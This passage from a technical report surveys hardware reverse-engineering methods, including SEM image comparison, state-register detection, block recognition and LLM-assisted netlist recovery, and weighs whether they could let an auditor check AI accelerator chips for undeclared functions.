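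Puschner and colleagues expected sharper images, a clean room and machine learning to improve the results. These would probably help, but Dorschel and colleagues found that in all four generations some cells with different functions look practically the same in images of this kind, largely because of the cells' design rather than the image quality.

The imaging times also give some idea of what inspecting an accelerator would take. The microscope spent about 36 hours on the 28-nanometre chip, and GH100 is about 850 times as large as the area the team examined there. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of GH100, and fifty would need less than a month. This estimate is crude. It may be too high because the microscope probably photographed more of the chip than the area in the table, or too low because the smaller features of a newer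 chip need more magnification. But a government that cared enough could presumably afford fifty microscopes, so imaging time alone doesn't rule out a comparison of this kind.

### What a match can establish

The comparison needed only a few hours of computing per chip because the software just had to check whether each cell looked like what the design file showed at that spot. An analyst without a design file has to recover every wire on every layer, then work out what each cell does, which cells form registers and what the whole circuit is for. Errors also do less damage in a comparison. A misread cell causes one false alarm or one missed change, whereas in an unknown netlist the same error could stop an analyst from recognising a multiplier.

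The experiment was manageable partly because it left out the wires. The blue team photographed only the layer with the cells, so a chip with the right cells but different wiring could have passed. For a full comparison, a laboratory would also need to strip and photograph the metal layers one by one, as in a full recovery. This would still be easier than a full recovery because the file would show where every wire should be.

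A more basic limitation is that a match shows only that the chip and the layout file agree. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design is harmless and that any tampering happens during manufacturing or transport, as do Dorschel and colleagues. This makes sense for a company that trusts its designers and worries about its foundry. In an audit of an AI chip, however, the auditor suspects the maker, who would also supply the reference design. If the maker had designed in a circuit that shuts the chip down on command, it would be in both the layout file and the silicon, and the two would match.

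The comparison would still be very useful to an auditor, because it would show that the layout file describes the real chip. The auditor could then derive a netlist from the file and analyse that, without the errors that come from stripping and photographing a chip. If the maker provided a netlist with signal names and module boundaries, the auditor could check it against the layout. If they matched, the netlist's connections would be right, though its names might still be misleading. Unlike a company that compares a chip with its own files, the auditor wouldn't have to trust the design, but would have to search it for undeclared functions.

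Makers have a strong reason to refuse to share the layout file, since it contains nearly everything a competitor would want to know about the chip. They might be more willing to share a reduced file. The design files in the experiment's public data set, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contain only cell outlines and anonymous labels showing which cells are of the same type. That is enough to compare the cells with the images, and Dorschel and colleagues worked with these same files. But the files contain no wires, so nobody could derive a netlist from them. An auditor given only such a file could confirm that the chip matches it but would learn almost nothing about what the chip does.

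A match also applies only to the chip that the laboratory took apart and to others made from the same masks. A maker that chose the samples could hand over chips made from clean masks and ship different ones to customers. Unless the auditor had monitored fabrication, the samples would have to be chosen at random from the chips that the maker delivered.

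## Benchmark tests of methods that find state registers and control logic

An auditor who has a netlist must next find out what its circuits do. The datapath is easier to identify than the control logic, because adders and multipliers look much alike in every chip and can be compared with a library of known circuits. Designers write the control logic afresh for each product, so there is usually nothing to compare it with. It is also a likely place to find traces of an undeclared function. Geist, Meade and colleagues write in *RELIC-FUN* that a common kind of hardware malware responds to an unlikely combination of inputs by entering a state the designer never intended. The attacker typically adds such states to an existing state machine.

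To recover a state machine, an analyst first finds the flip-flops that form its state register, then works out the states and transitions. Brunner, Hepp and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Human-Readable State Machine Extraction*, describe the second step as having an exact solution. That solution requires the right flip-flops and the right reset state, which is the state in which the machine starts. Analysts have only heuristics for finding the flip-flops, and these work on many circuits but fail on others. Most of the research and nearly all of the benchmark tests therefore concern the first step.

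Most of the papers use "register" to mean a single flip-flop, so all counts below are in flip-flops. A state flip-flop is one that belongs to a state register.

### Feedback and control signals

The oldest approach looks for feedback from a flip-flop's output to its own input. Brunner (2024), in *New Perspectives on Sequential Reverse Engineering and Obfuscation*, traces this test to a 2001 patent. As the toy circuit showed, the test also picks out flip-flops that hold running totals, and many datapaths contain such flip-flops.

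The test can also miss real state flip-flops. Brunner gives the example of b11, a small standard test circuit whose state machine has nine states and a four-bit state register. The states 0000 and 1000 differ only in the leading bit and both lead only to 0001. The old value of that bit therefore never directly affects the next state, and the synthesis tool removed its direct feedback path.

In 2010, Shi and colleagues added a second condition, that a state flip-flop must also affect a control signal, such as a multiplexer's select line or a register's enable input. Whether this works can depend on the synthesis tool. In the toy netlist, f1 controls the total through two AND gates, so a literal search for select lines and enable inputs would discard the one real state flip-flop. If the tool had built the same circuit with multiplexers, f1 would drive their select lines and meet the condition.

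Many methods also look for strongly connected components. In a netlist, such a component is a set of flip-flops in which a signal can travel from each one to every other, perhaps over several clock cycles, and to which no further flip-flop can be added. The flip-flops of a state machine usually influence one another, so they should fall into the same component, and a standard algorithm finds all the components quickly. But other flip-flops often fall into it as well. Brunner checked 22 designs with one state machine each, and the component matched the state register exactly in only eight. In cr_div, a design with 4,172 flip-flops, the component contained 2,060, of which four held the state.

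This test would not separate any flip-flops if all those on a chip were in the same component, which is plausible. Karadağ and colleagues write that feedback loops in real designs often merge control logic and datapath into a single large component, although several published methods assume that the state machine forms a small, separate component.

### Comparing fan-in cones

*Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security* (Meade, Jin and colleagues, 2016) introduced RELIC, a method that looks for the datapath and treats the rest as control logic. The bits of a data word usually go through the same computation, so their fan-in cones look alike. Each state flip-flop tends to have its own transition logic, so a flip-flop whose cone resembles no other is probably part of the control logic.

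RELIC first rewrites the netlist so that it contains only AND, OR and NOT gates, and merges gates where it can, so that equivalent logic is more likely to have the same shape. It then gives each pair of flip-flops a similarity score between 0 and 1. For two points i and j in the netlist, with n and m inputs, the score at search depth d is:

```
0                        if i and j are different types of gate
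min(n, m) / max(n, m)    if d = 0
M / max(n, m)            otherwise
```

M is the largest number of inputs of i that can be paired with different inputs of j, where each pair must reach a threshold score at depth d − 1. The calculation therefore moves back through the two cones one gate at a time.

Suppose an AND gate with three inputs feeds one flip-flop and an AND gate with four inputs feeds another. If all three inputs of the first gate match different inputs of the second, the score is 3/4. If two of the three resemble only the same input of the second gate, only one of them can be matched to it, and the score falls to 2/4. A second threshold determines whether the flip-flops count as similar. A pair with a score of 3/4 would count at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

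Finally, RELIC counts how many other flip-flops each flip-flop is similar to, and normally classifies those with none as control logic. In the toy circuit, f2 and f3 have cones of the same shape, so their similarity score is 1. After the rewriting, an OR gate feeds each of them and an AND gate feeds f1, so f1 scores 0 with both. RELIC would correctly classify f1 as control logic. But if the total were only one bit wide, f2 would have no similar flip-flop either, and RELIC would wrongly classify it as control logic too.

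Meade and colleagues tested RELIC on four designs. The largest was an encryption circuit with 12,576 gates and 3,968 flip-flops, and RELIC classified every flip-flop correctly in four minutes. Its accuracy was 95.3 percent on a circuit for RSA encryption and 89.1 percent on the 8051, a simple processor. It did worst on the smallest design, an RS232 serial interface with 168 gates and 59 flip-flops, where its accuracy was 79.6 percent. RELIC missed no control flip-flops in any of the four designs, so all its errors were false alarms. On the serial interface, it flagged about a third of the flip-flops as control logic, when only a tenth were. Meade and colleagues attribute this to the circuit's two independent modules, whose flip-flops can resemble each other by chance.

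These scores depend on the settings. For the 8051, Meade and colleagues used a smaller search depth and a higher threshold, but an analyst with an unknown netlist can't check which settings give the right answer. In *ReIGNN*, Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo (2021) ran their own version of RELIC on ten designs, using three combinations of settings from earlier papers. For one state encoding, RELIC's average recall ranged from 24 to 88 percent across the three combinations. On an encryption circuit with 15 state flip-flops, RELIC found none of them with two of the three combinations.

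RELIC also has to compare every flip-flop with every other. In 2019, Brunner and two colleagues published a faster version, fastRELIC, which sorts flip-flops into groups as it goes. It compares each new flip-flop with one member of each group and assumes that the other members would give a similar result. Flip-flops left alone or in very small groups are the candidates for state flip-flops, and fastRELIC drops any that have no feedback path. When it compares two cones, it also compares each with an inverted copy of the other, because synthesis tools often store a bit in inverted form. fastRELIC was up to 100 times as fast as RELIC, but it still has to make nearly all the comparisons when hardly any flip-flops resemble each other.

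Both versions compare the shape of the logic, which optimisation can change without changing the function. Geist and colleagues give the example of an adder built from identical one-bit units, where a synthesis tool may merge the unit at either end with neighbouring logic, so that it no longer resembles the others and looks like control logic. Their 2020 method, RELIC-FUN, instead takes a small piece of logic in front of each flip-flop, usually with four to six inputs, and compares the pieces' truth tables. Two pieces match if they compute the same function for some ordering of their inputs.

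The researchers tested RELIC and RELIC-FUN on seven designs with up to 11,175 gates, before and after a further round of optimisation, and judged the highest-ranked signals by hand. In the 8051 processor before this optimisation, 63 percent of RELIC's candidates were important control signals, compared with 47 percent of RELIC-FUN's. After it, 57 percent of RELIC's seven candidates were important control signals, compared with all six of RELIC-FUN's. Because the researchers examined only the highest-ranked signals, they could not tell how many control signals either method missed.

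### Grouping flip-flops by data flow and position

Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, criticised the field's reliance on such settings, which they call "magic" values. Their method, DANA, has no thresholds for the user to set. It also has a different goal, which is to sort all the flip-flops into registers without identifying which registers hold a state.

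DANA discards the gates and keeps only a map of which flip-flops feed which. Each flip-flop starts in its own group. Nine procedures then merge or split groups, for example by merging those that receive data from the same predecessors or have the same number of successors. In the toy circuit, f2 and f3 each have two predecessors (f1 and itself) and one successor, while f1 has one predecessor and three successors. Some rules always apply; for example, flip-flops with different clock signals can't share a group. DANA runs every combination of two procedures, combines the results by vote, and repeats the process with the winning grouping until the grouping stops changing.

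Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine designs, which had between 151 and 22,134 flip-flops when synthesised for ordinary chips. They scored its groups of flip-flops on two measures, each running from 0 to 1. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well the groups agree overall with the true registers. Purity is the share of flip-flops that belong to the most common true register in their group. On the largest design, an open-source security chip called OpenTitan, DANA finished in under three minutes and scored 0.90 for NMI and 0.91 for purity. Across the nine designs, NMI ranged from 0.67 to 0.97.

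A result with low purity can still be useful. On a circuit for the DES cipher, purity was only 0.48 because DANA merged each round's 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit group. The largest true register makes up 56/120, or 0.47, of such a group. All 16 rounds were still plainly visible. When the researchers gave DANA the expected register sizes, it separated the three registers, and purity rose to 0.98.

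Two further experiments are closer to an audit. In the first, the researchers looked for OpenTitan's encryption hardware. They knew from its documentation which algorithms it supports, and so roughly what size the registers would be. DANA's map showed only four clusters of registers with suitable sizes, and the researchers used the connections between registers to identify which clusters were the two encryption units. The official design confirmed this almost entirely. In the second, they modified an encryption unit by adding a circuit that outputs the secret key when it receives a particular input. The map then showed a path that shouldn't have been there, from the key register to the output. Both experiments relied on knowing what the design was supposed to contain. An auditor could get this knowledge from a maker's declaration, but the declaration would help less with finding a function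 that the maker had left out of it.

DANA is less suited to finding state registers. Its voting step avoids groupings that leave flip-flops in groups of fewer than eight, on the assumption that data mostly flows through large registers and small ones handle control. This is sensible for recovering the datapath, but many state registers in these benchmarks have only three or four bits.

Xu and Pagliarini (2026), in *Layout and Dataflow Analysis*, extended DANA to use cell positions. Layout software tends to place the flip-flops of a register close together, so their method, LADA, stops DANA from merging groups that are far apart. It then reconsiders the final groups using both their positions and their connections. An auditor would normally have the cell positions, since both a layout file and microscope images show them.

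Xu and Pagliarini chose LADA's settings by testing it on DANA's nine designs, so their 60 additional designs are the fairer test. They also synthesised every design with and without clock gating, a power-saving technique that stops the clock to registers that don't need to change. Clock gating helps an analyst because flip-flops in the same register then tend to share a branch of the clock network. The average NMI scores were:

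| | DANA | LADA |
|---|---|---|
| 9 designs, with clock gating | 0.858 | 0.951 |
| 60 designs, with clock gating | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| 9 designs, without clock gating | 0.557 | 0.648 |
| 60 designs, without clock gating | 0.525 | 0.574 |

Clock gating affects the results far more than the choice of method does. It is common in commercial chips, so the upper rows are probably more relevant to an accelerator, but a method that depends so much on clock gating could do badly on any part of a chip that lacks it. The positions also came from layouts that the researchers generated with design software, not from images of a real chip.

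The averages are a poor measure of how well a method finds state registers. In a design with 22,000 flip-flops, fifty four-bit state registers would make up less than one percent of the total, so a method could get every one of them wrong and still score well. Xu and Pagliarini remark that the registers on which LADA does worse are typically small and therefore of less interest to an analyst. However, small registers are of more interest to an analyst who is looking for control logic.

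### Neural networks

Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues presented ReIGNN in 2021 and described it as the first method to classify flip-flops with a graph neural network. Such a network describes each gate with a list of numbers, which it repeatedly updates using the lists of neighbouring gates. ReIGNN does this three times, so a flip-flop's description reflects the circuit up to three connections away. The initial numbers include the type of gate, its number of connections, and two measures of how central it is in the whole netlist. Control signals go to many parts of a chip, so state flip-flops should be more central than data flip-flops. The researchers trained the network on designs whose flip-flops were already labelled and always tested it on a design left out of training.

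ReIGNN then corrects the network's classifications. If a flagged flip-flop has no feedback loop or isn't part of a strongly connected component, ReIGNN reclassifies it as data. On a small state-machine circuit, this raised the balanced accuracy from 63 to 95 percent. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of state flip-flops that the method flags and the share of data flip-flops that it doesn't flag.) The correction did little for a UART, another kind of serial interface, where the final balanced accuracy was about 75 percent. ReIGNN classified the UART's counters as state registers, and the correction didn't change this because counters have feedback loops. Whether this is an error depends partly on the definition of a state register, since a counter also steps through a series of states.

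The test used ten designs with up to 4,172 flip-flops and about 34,500 gates, each in several versions. Across all versions, ReIGNN averaged 97.5 percent recall and 96.9 percent balanced accuracy. In the encryption circuit, which has 15 state flip-flops among 2,994, ReIGNN found 14 or 15 of them and wrongly flagged nine to eleven others, for a precision of about 60 percent. RELIC, with its best settings, wrongly flagged between 55 and 71.

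*RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combines a neural network with RELIC's original idea. For each flip-flop, the method takes the fan-in cone to a depth of six gates, or less if it reaches another flip-flop first. The network learns to compress and reconstruct these cones, so it needs no labeled examples. It reduces each flip-flop to a single number, and flip-flops with nearly equal numbers form a group. The method classifies flip-flops in groups of fewer than four as state flip-flops, because the researchers assume that a data word has at least four bits.

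They tested it on 19 designs, and it found every state flip-flop in all of them. Its average precision was 30.49 percent, compared with 18.62 percent for fastRELIC and 18.99 percent for ReIGNN. These averages don't cover the same designs, because neither rival had finished the largest one after 24 hours. On the 18 designs that all three completed, RELIC-GNN's average precision was about 32.2 percent, so the published figures slightly understate its lead. The precision on some of the larger designs was:

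| Design | Flip-flops | State flip-flops | fastRELIC | ReIGNN | RELIC-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UART | 604 | 7 | 21.21% | 2.85% | 53.81% |
| Memory controller | 1,051 | 66 | 27.07% | 29.09% | 25.29% |
| GCM-AES encryption | 1,696 | 10 | 4.17% | 5.75% | 29.41% |
| 8051 processor | 2,642 | 4 | 1.74% | 1.14% | 3.33% |
| cr_div | 4,171 | 3 | 3.71% | 0.77% | 27.27% |
| Digital signature unit | 113,432 | 10 | no result | no result | 0.58% |

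The figures for the competing methods may be unreliable because Pan and colleagues couldn't obtain the original programs and wrote their own versions. Their version of ReIGNN had a precision of 2.81 percent on an encryption circuit, while Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues' original had reached about 60 percent on a very similar one. The two groups used different cell libraries, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The results for the RELIC family also conflict. On these encryption circuits, Pan and colleagues' fastRELIC found every state flip-flop, while Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues' RELIC found none with nearly the same thresholds. Some of the gains that each new paper reports may therefore come from how its authors reimplemented the older methods.

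The digital signature unit has ten state flip-flops, and RELIC-GNN flagged all ten. Its precision of 0.58 percent implies that it flagged about 1,720 flip-flops in total (10 / 0.0058), so about 1,710 of the flags were wrong. State flip-flops are so rare in this unit that even a small rate of false alarms among the data flip-flops produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. Accuracy is a poor measure for the same reason. RELIC-GNN labeled about 98.5 percent of all the flip-flops correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored 99.99 percent.

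The result is still somewhat useful, because the method narrowed the search from 113,432 flip-flops to about 1,720, each about 66 times as likely to hold a state as one chosen at random. A person could conceivably check a list of that length or apply a second method to it. Brunner tested such a second method on the output of fastRELIC and another program from the RELIC family. It removes candidates until each remaining pair has a path between them in at least one direction. This reduced false alarms on many designs and never removed a real state flip-flop. A stricter version, which requires paths in both directions, removed more false alarms but also some real state flip-flops.

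### From a state register to a state graph

After identifying the state flip-flops, an analyst can build a state transition graph, which shows every state the machine can reach and the conditions for moving between them. The basic procedure Brunner describes starts by collecting the gates on paths that start and end at state flip-flops, and any other signals that feed those gates. This gives a Boolean function for the next value of each state flip-flop. Starting from the reset state, the analyst's software tries every combination of the other inputs and records which state follows and under what condition. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear.

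In the toy circuit, the function for f1 is:

next f1 = p1 AND NOT f1

If the reset state is 0, the machine stays there while p1 is 0 and moves to state 1 when p1 is 1. From state 1, it returns to 0 whatever the value of p1. No new states appear, so the graph is complete. The machine has two states, idle and busy, and p1 must be the start signal.

If the list of state flip-flops is missing one, the software at this step treats that flip-flop's output as just another input. A machine with four states and a two-bit register would then appear to have two states and an unexplained input. Flip-flops listed by mistake do less damage to correctness, but they greatly increase the number of possible states. Ten flip-flops can hold at most 1,024 different states, while the roughly 1,720 that RELIC-GNN flagged in the digital signature unit could in principle hold more than 10^500. The software would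 need to visit only the states that the circuit can reach, but with that many data flip-flops on the list, there could still be far too many.

Trying every input combination is another bottleneck, because each additional input doubles the number of combinations. If a transition depended on one particular 64-bit value, enumeration would be as hopeless as it is for a laboratory that tests the finished chip. To save time, some tools first remove flip-flops that are far from the state register. Others use a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true without trying them all. *Improving FSM State Enumeration Performance for Hardware Security with RECUT and REFSM-SAT* (Geist, Meade and colleagues, 2023) presents two tools. The first isolates the part of the netlist that feeds the state flip-flops, and the second finds the states. The second is faster than its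 predecessor, but according to Brunner it doesn't provide the conditions for the transitions, so an auditor would see that an odd state exists without learning what triggers it.

Even a complete graph shows only what the machine can do. To recognise a state as undeclared, the auditor also needs to know which states the designer intended.

### The difference in size

The digital signature unit is by far the largest design in these tests, with 1,318,598 gates. Makers of AI accelerators publish transistor counts instead of gate counts, so any comparison is rough. If the average gate in the unit has ten transistors, which is probably an overestimate, the unit has about 13 million. Nvidia's GH100 has 80 billion, or about 6,000 times as many. Some of the GH100's transistors are in memory, which an analyst wouldn't have to sort flip-flop by flip-flop, so the ratio for logic alone is smaller, but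 almost certainly still in the thousands.

RELIC-GNN took up to 16 hours to analyze the unit on a desktop computer with one graphics card. If running time grew in proportion to design size, a chip 6,000 times as large would take about 11 years on the same computer, which a modest cluster could reduce to days. In the worst case that Pan and colleagues calculate, running time grows with the square of the number of flip-flops, and the same chip would take more than 60,000 years. RELIC-GNN also wrongly flagged about 1.5 percent of the unit's data flip-flops. At that rate, a chip with 100 million flip-flops would have about 1.5 million false alarms.

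Repetition may be a bigger problem than size. RELIC, fastRELIC and RELIC-GNN all assume that few or no other flip-flops resemble a state flip-flop. If GH100's 144 SMs are identical at the gate level, every state flip-flop in one SM has 143 exact copies elsewhere on the die. All three methods would then put it in a large group and classify it as data. Recall has been their strong point in several of the benchmarks, but it could drop sharply for the SMs' control logic.

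An analyst could avoid this by first separating the SMs and then examining only one of them. One analysis would then cover all 144, provided the analyst checked that the copies are the same. But a single SM is still a large circuit. If the SMs took up the whole die, each would have about 560 million transistors, some 40 times as many as the digital signature unit. The benchmark designs are mostly single processors, ciphers and interfaces, so the methods' scores on them are a poor guide to how well any of the methods would work on a chip made of hundreds of copies.

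## Benchmark tests of methods that recognise arithmetic units and other blocks

An auditor who has found the state registers still has to divide the netlist into blocks and identify each one to learn much about what the rest of the chip computes. Published methods do this better for arithmetic blocks than for any other kind.

### Dividing the netlist

Karadağ and colleagues describe several clues to which gates belong together. One is dense connectivity, since gates tend to have more connections within their own module than to other modules. Clustering algorithms therefore look for places where they can split the netlist by cutting few wires. An algorithm that only counted cut wires would cut off a single gate with three wires rather than separate two processor cores joined by 64. Azriel and colleagues describe an algorithm that avoids this by dividing the number of cut wires by the number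 left inside each part. A lone gate has no internal wires, so cutting it off scores very badly. Azriel and colleagues caution that nobody had yet proved that densely connected regions correspond to functions.

Another clue is physical proximity, which LADA uses to group flip-flops. A third is shared control signals. Flip-flops with the same enable signal usually hold bits of the same value, and DANA relies partly on this to group them into registers.

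These clues may give different groupings on an accelerator. Each multiply-accumulate unit is presumably densely connected inside and has relatively few wires to its neighbours, so clustering might separate the units well. But if one enable signal starts and stops a whole row of units, grouping by control signals would put the whole row in one block. Both groupings could be useful, but the analyst has to decide what size of block to look for. Azriel and colleagues describe one clustering method with a setting for the size and number of clusters, which its developers adjusted for each design they studied.

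### Matching blocks to known circuits

After dividing the netlist, an analyst can compare each block with a library of known circuits, as *CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks that use hardware reverse engineering, describes. The simplest comparison is structural and looks for the same gates connected in the same way. It fails when a tool has built the same function differently. A half adder, for example, adds two one-bit numbers, a and b, and produces a sum bit s and a carry bit c. The textbook version has two gates:

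```
s = XOR(a, b)
c = AND(a, b)
```

This version uses NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1:

```
n1 = NAND(a, b)
n2 = NAND(a, n1)
n3 = NAND(b, n1)
s  = NAND(n2, n3)
c  = NOT(n1)
```

The two circuits always give the same outputs, but a structural search for the first would miss the second. Some methods therefore accept approximate matches. Azriel and colleagues describe one that gave promising results on circuits of a few thousand gates, although it only produces candidates for a person to check.

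Functional matching compares what the circuits compute, so it would treat both half adders as the same. Its main difficulty is working out which wire is which. A block with 16 inputs has about 21 trillion possible input orders, too many to try. In arithmetic circuits, the outputs that each input affects can help identify it. In a four-bit adder, the lowest bit of either number can affect all five output bits, while the highest can affect only two. An analyst can also simulate the block with one input set to 1 and the rest to 0. An adder will then output the place value of that input, such as 4 for the third bit.

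Functional matching also needs accurate block boundaries. If the partitioning step leaves out one gate of an adder, the remaining block no longer performs addition. Karadağ and colleagues criticise several identification methods for assuming that an earlier step has divided the netlist perfectly.

### Proving that a guess is right

An analyst who thinks a block is an adder can confirm it with formal equivalence checking, which looks for an input that makes the block and a reference adder produce different outputs. A half adder has only four input combinations, so the checker can try them all. A 64-bit adder has 2^128, which is too many to try, but the checker can use a SAT solver. The solver either finds an input for which the outputs differ, proves that there is none, or runs out of time.

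A check that runs out of time proves neither a match nor a difference. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier program, WolFEx, nevertheless reports a match if it finds no difference within the time limit.

SAT solvers do especially badly on multipliers because they work best when the two circuits share many internal signals, and two multipliers with different architectures may share very few. *ReVEAL* (2025) presents a way to choose a better reference. Its developers built and formally certified a library of multipliers with various sizes and architectures. Given an unknown multiplier, their program examines the logic behind the lowest and highest output bits, picks out the small adders in it, and uses a graph neural network to infer the architecture. The analyst must already know that the block is a multiplier.

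Tang and colleagues use algebra for circuits with many multiplications. They treat each bit as the number 0 or 1, so the half adder's outputs become:

s = a + b − 2ab

c = ab

The carry bit is worth 2, so the number that the circuit outputs is:

s + 2c = (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b

This proves that the circuit adds correctly for every input. If image-recognition software had mistaken the AND gate for an OR gate, c would be a + b − ab and the output would be 3a + 3b − 4ab. With a = 1 and b = 0, the output would be 3 instead of 1, so the proof would fail. The same method works on larger circuits, because a program can prove many small identities like this one and use them to simplify the whole expression.

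A proof of this kind is much stronger evidence than a similarity score. But it shows only which function the block in the recovered netlist computes, not what the chip uses that function for.

### GNN-RE and its scores

*GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) divides a netlist into blocks and names them in one step. A trained graph neural network labels each gate as part of an adder, a multiplier or another type of block, so the boundaries appear where the labels change. For arithmetic circuits, each gate starts with a list of 33 numbers describing its connections to the circuit's inputs and outputs, the number of wires that enter and leave it, and how many gates of each type are within two connections of it. Like ReIGNN, the network updates each gate's list using the lists of neighbouring gates. It learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

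The researchers generated most of their circuits themselves. A typical one contains an adder, a multiplier and a comparator that decides which result to use. The largest dataset has 37 circuits with 104,727 gates in total, of which 96,251 served for training and 6,538 for testing. GNN-RE labelled 98.87 percent of the test gates correctly:

| Type of block | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Adder | 97.51% | 96.24% |
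| Multiplier | 99.14% | 99.61% |
| Control logic | 94.74% | 97.50% |
| Comparator | 100% | 97.39% |
| Subtractor | 100% | 94.88% |

More than a third of the gates in the control logic are multiplexers, so GNN-RE's score on that logic is weak evidence of how well it would recognise a state machine. The published average accuracy of 98.82 percent covers nine datasets. It excludes a tenth dataset of counters, shift registers and small state machines, on which accuracy was 88 percent. That test had only 72 gates, so it isn't strong evidence of how well GNN-RE recognises such circuits.

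Overall accuracy also overstates performance because multipliers are much larger than the other blocks. Alrahis and colleagues gave the same input features to a simpler classifier that doesn't pass information between gates. It reached 81.43 percent accuracy on the largest dataset while hardly separating the classes. GNN-RE clearly does better. Labelling part of a multiplier as an adder made up 40 percent of GNN-RE's errors and was its most common mistake. This is understandable because a multiplier adds up many partial products.

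Unlike a fixed library, GNN-RE can recognise variants absent from its training data. When trained without the carry-skip adder architecture, the network still labelled 87.28 percent of that adder's gates correctly. A majority vote over the gate labels then identified the whole circuit correctly.

An accelerator would be harder to analyse for several reasons. GNN-RE labels gates by type of block, so two adjacent multipliers would look like one, and an accelerator has hundreds of thousands of multipliers. Karadağ and colleagues note that the test netlists had no logic merged across module boundaries, whereas synthesis tools often merge it on real chips. An accelerator also has far more than five types of block. GNN-RE's accuracy didn't fall when the number of types rose from three to five, but the accuracy of an earlier neural network that Azriel and colleagues describe fell from at least 97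 percent with one type to between 75 and 80 percent with nine.

GNN-RE also requires the analyst to choose training circuits that suit the chip. Alrahis and colleagues assume that the analyst chooses them using a high-level description of the chip's functions, which in an audit would probably be the maker's declaration. The network assigns every gate to one of the classes it was trained on and has no "none of these" class. If the chip contained an undeclared encryption unit, a network trained only on arithmetic would label that unit's gates as adders, comparators and so on.

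### A test on lookup tables

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips that their owners can reconfigure. They have lookup tables instead of fixed gates, and each table stores an output for every combination of its inputs. A table with four inputs can hold any of 65,536 functions. According to Azriel and colleagues, these fall into 222 classes if an analyst ignores the order of the inputs and whether signals are inverted, which makes functional matching much easier.

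In *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) tested a set of tools on open-source arithmetic circuits, signal-processing circuits and processors. They replaced all signal names with random ones and had the design software remove the module hierarchy. Their tools look for carry chains, the dedicated wiring that FPGAs use to pass carries from one bit to the next, and compare the functions in the lookup tables with known ones. Depending on the design, the tools assigned 34 to 100 percent of the elements to a known operation or module.

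These designs are more realistic than GNN-RE's small arithmetic circuits, which may be one reason for the wide range. But carry chains are a large clue, and an ordinary AI accelerator doesn't have them, so an analyst has to reconstruct its half adders from patterns of XOR gates.

### Functions missing from the library

The unexplained elements probably matter more to an auditor than the explained ones. A method that uses a library can recognise only the functions the library contains. Azriel and colleagues consider the library's limited size the main weakness of this approach, and argue that if all possible circuits fitted in a library, chips wouldn't be so diverse. Some researchers use templates that each cover a family of circuits, such as all counters with some control signals. Templates let a method recognise more functions, but someone still has to think of each family in advance.

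An auditor could add every publicly known cipher to the library, which would help find a standard cipher but not a shutdown circuit that the maker designed from scratch. The best use of a library may therefore be to identify all the declared functions, so that the auditor can examine whatever is left.

How well that works depends on how much is left. A DES cipher in one set of benchmarks has 3,375 gates, or perhaps 34,000 transistors at ten per gate. If each of GH100's streaming multiprocessors has up to 560 million transistors, as estimated above, matching 99 percent of one would leave 5.6 million transistors unexplained, enough for more than 150 such ciphers. Someone would have to search the remainder for anything suspicious, and much of it would be ordinary logic that connects the named blocks.

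### Language models

Two papers from November 2026 use language models to turn netlists back into readable hardware code, with formal checks on the results. Neither method depends entirely on a fixed list of functions.

In RTLREX, the program that Tang and colleagues built, a language model chooses which analysis tools to run, interprets the results and revises its guess if a check fails. One tool fits a formula to the circuit's behaviour:

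y = (c₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + …) mod 2^w

Here y is the output, w is its width in bits, and each t is an input, the square of an input or the product of two inputs. The tool has to find the coefficients c. Suppose a circuit computes 5 + 3a + ab. With both inputs at 0, it outputs 5. Setting only a to 1 gives 8, so a contributes 3, and setting only b to 1 still gives 5. Setting both to 1 gives 9, which is 1 more than the inputs' separate contributions would give and suggests the product ab.

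The language model helps when this kind of fitting isn't enough. For one netlist, the tools found no formula and the model's first attempt at the code failed the equivalence check. The model then selected tests near a suspicious boundary. A sum of 511 counted as 511, but a sum of 512 counted as −512, which showed that the circuit treated the sum as a signed ten-bit number. The corrected code passed the equivalence check.

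RTLREX recovered readable code for all 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest, and Tang and colleagues proved every result equivalent to the original. Two earlier programs that don't use language models had recovered 23 and 26. These results are excellent, but the problems are somewhat convenient. The netlists contain no flip-flops and their inputs are already grouped into numbers, so the partitioning is in effect already done.

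In another test, RTLREX produced exact code for all 100 truth tables it was given, which list a circuit's output for every input. For 80, the code expressed a recognisable calculation, often in the low-precision number formats that AI chips use. For the other 20, the code was only a collection of operations on single bits, so an auditor could be certain it was correct without knowing what the circuit was for.

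Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, used a more realistic task. Their netlists contain flip-flops, and they removed all names, including those of the inputs and outputs. Their program, LOCA, groups related flip-flops and gives all the logic that feeds each group to a separate language-model agent, which rewrites it as compact code. A formal checker either proves each rewrite correct or returns a counterexample. If a rewrite keeps failing, LOCA retains the original gates. Other agents combine the pieces, and the checker compares the finished code with the whole netlist.

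A plain copy of the netlist would pass these checks too. The researchers therefore counted a run as successful only if the code was provably equivalent and contained at least 60 percent fewer Boolean operators than the netlist. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of 21 combinations of model and design. Giving the model the whole netlist at once worked on six. Some of the results were:

| Design | Gates | Model | Whole netlist | LOCA |
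|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small controller (b09) | 105 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 13 | 8 of 10 |
| 16-entry queue | 486 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 13 | 10 of 10 |
| Serial interface | 882 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Small RISC-V processor | 1,648 | GPT-6.1-sol | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DES cipher | 3,375 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

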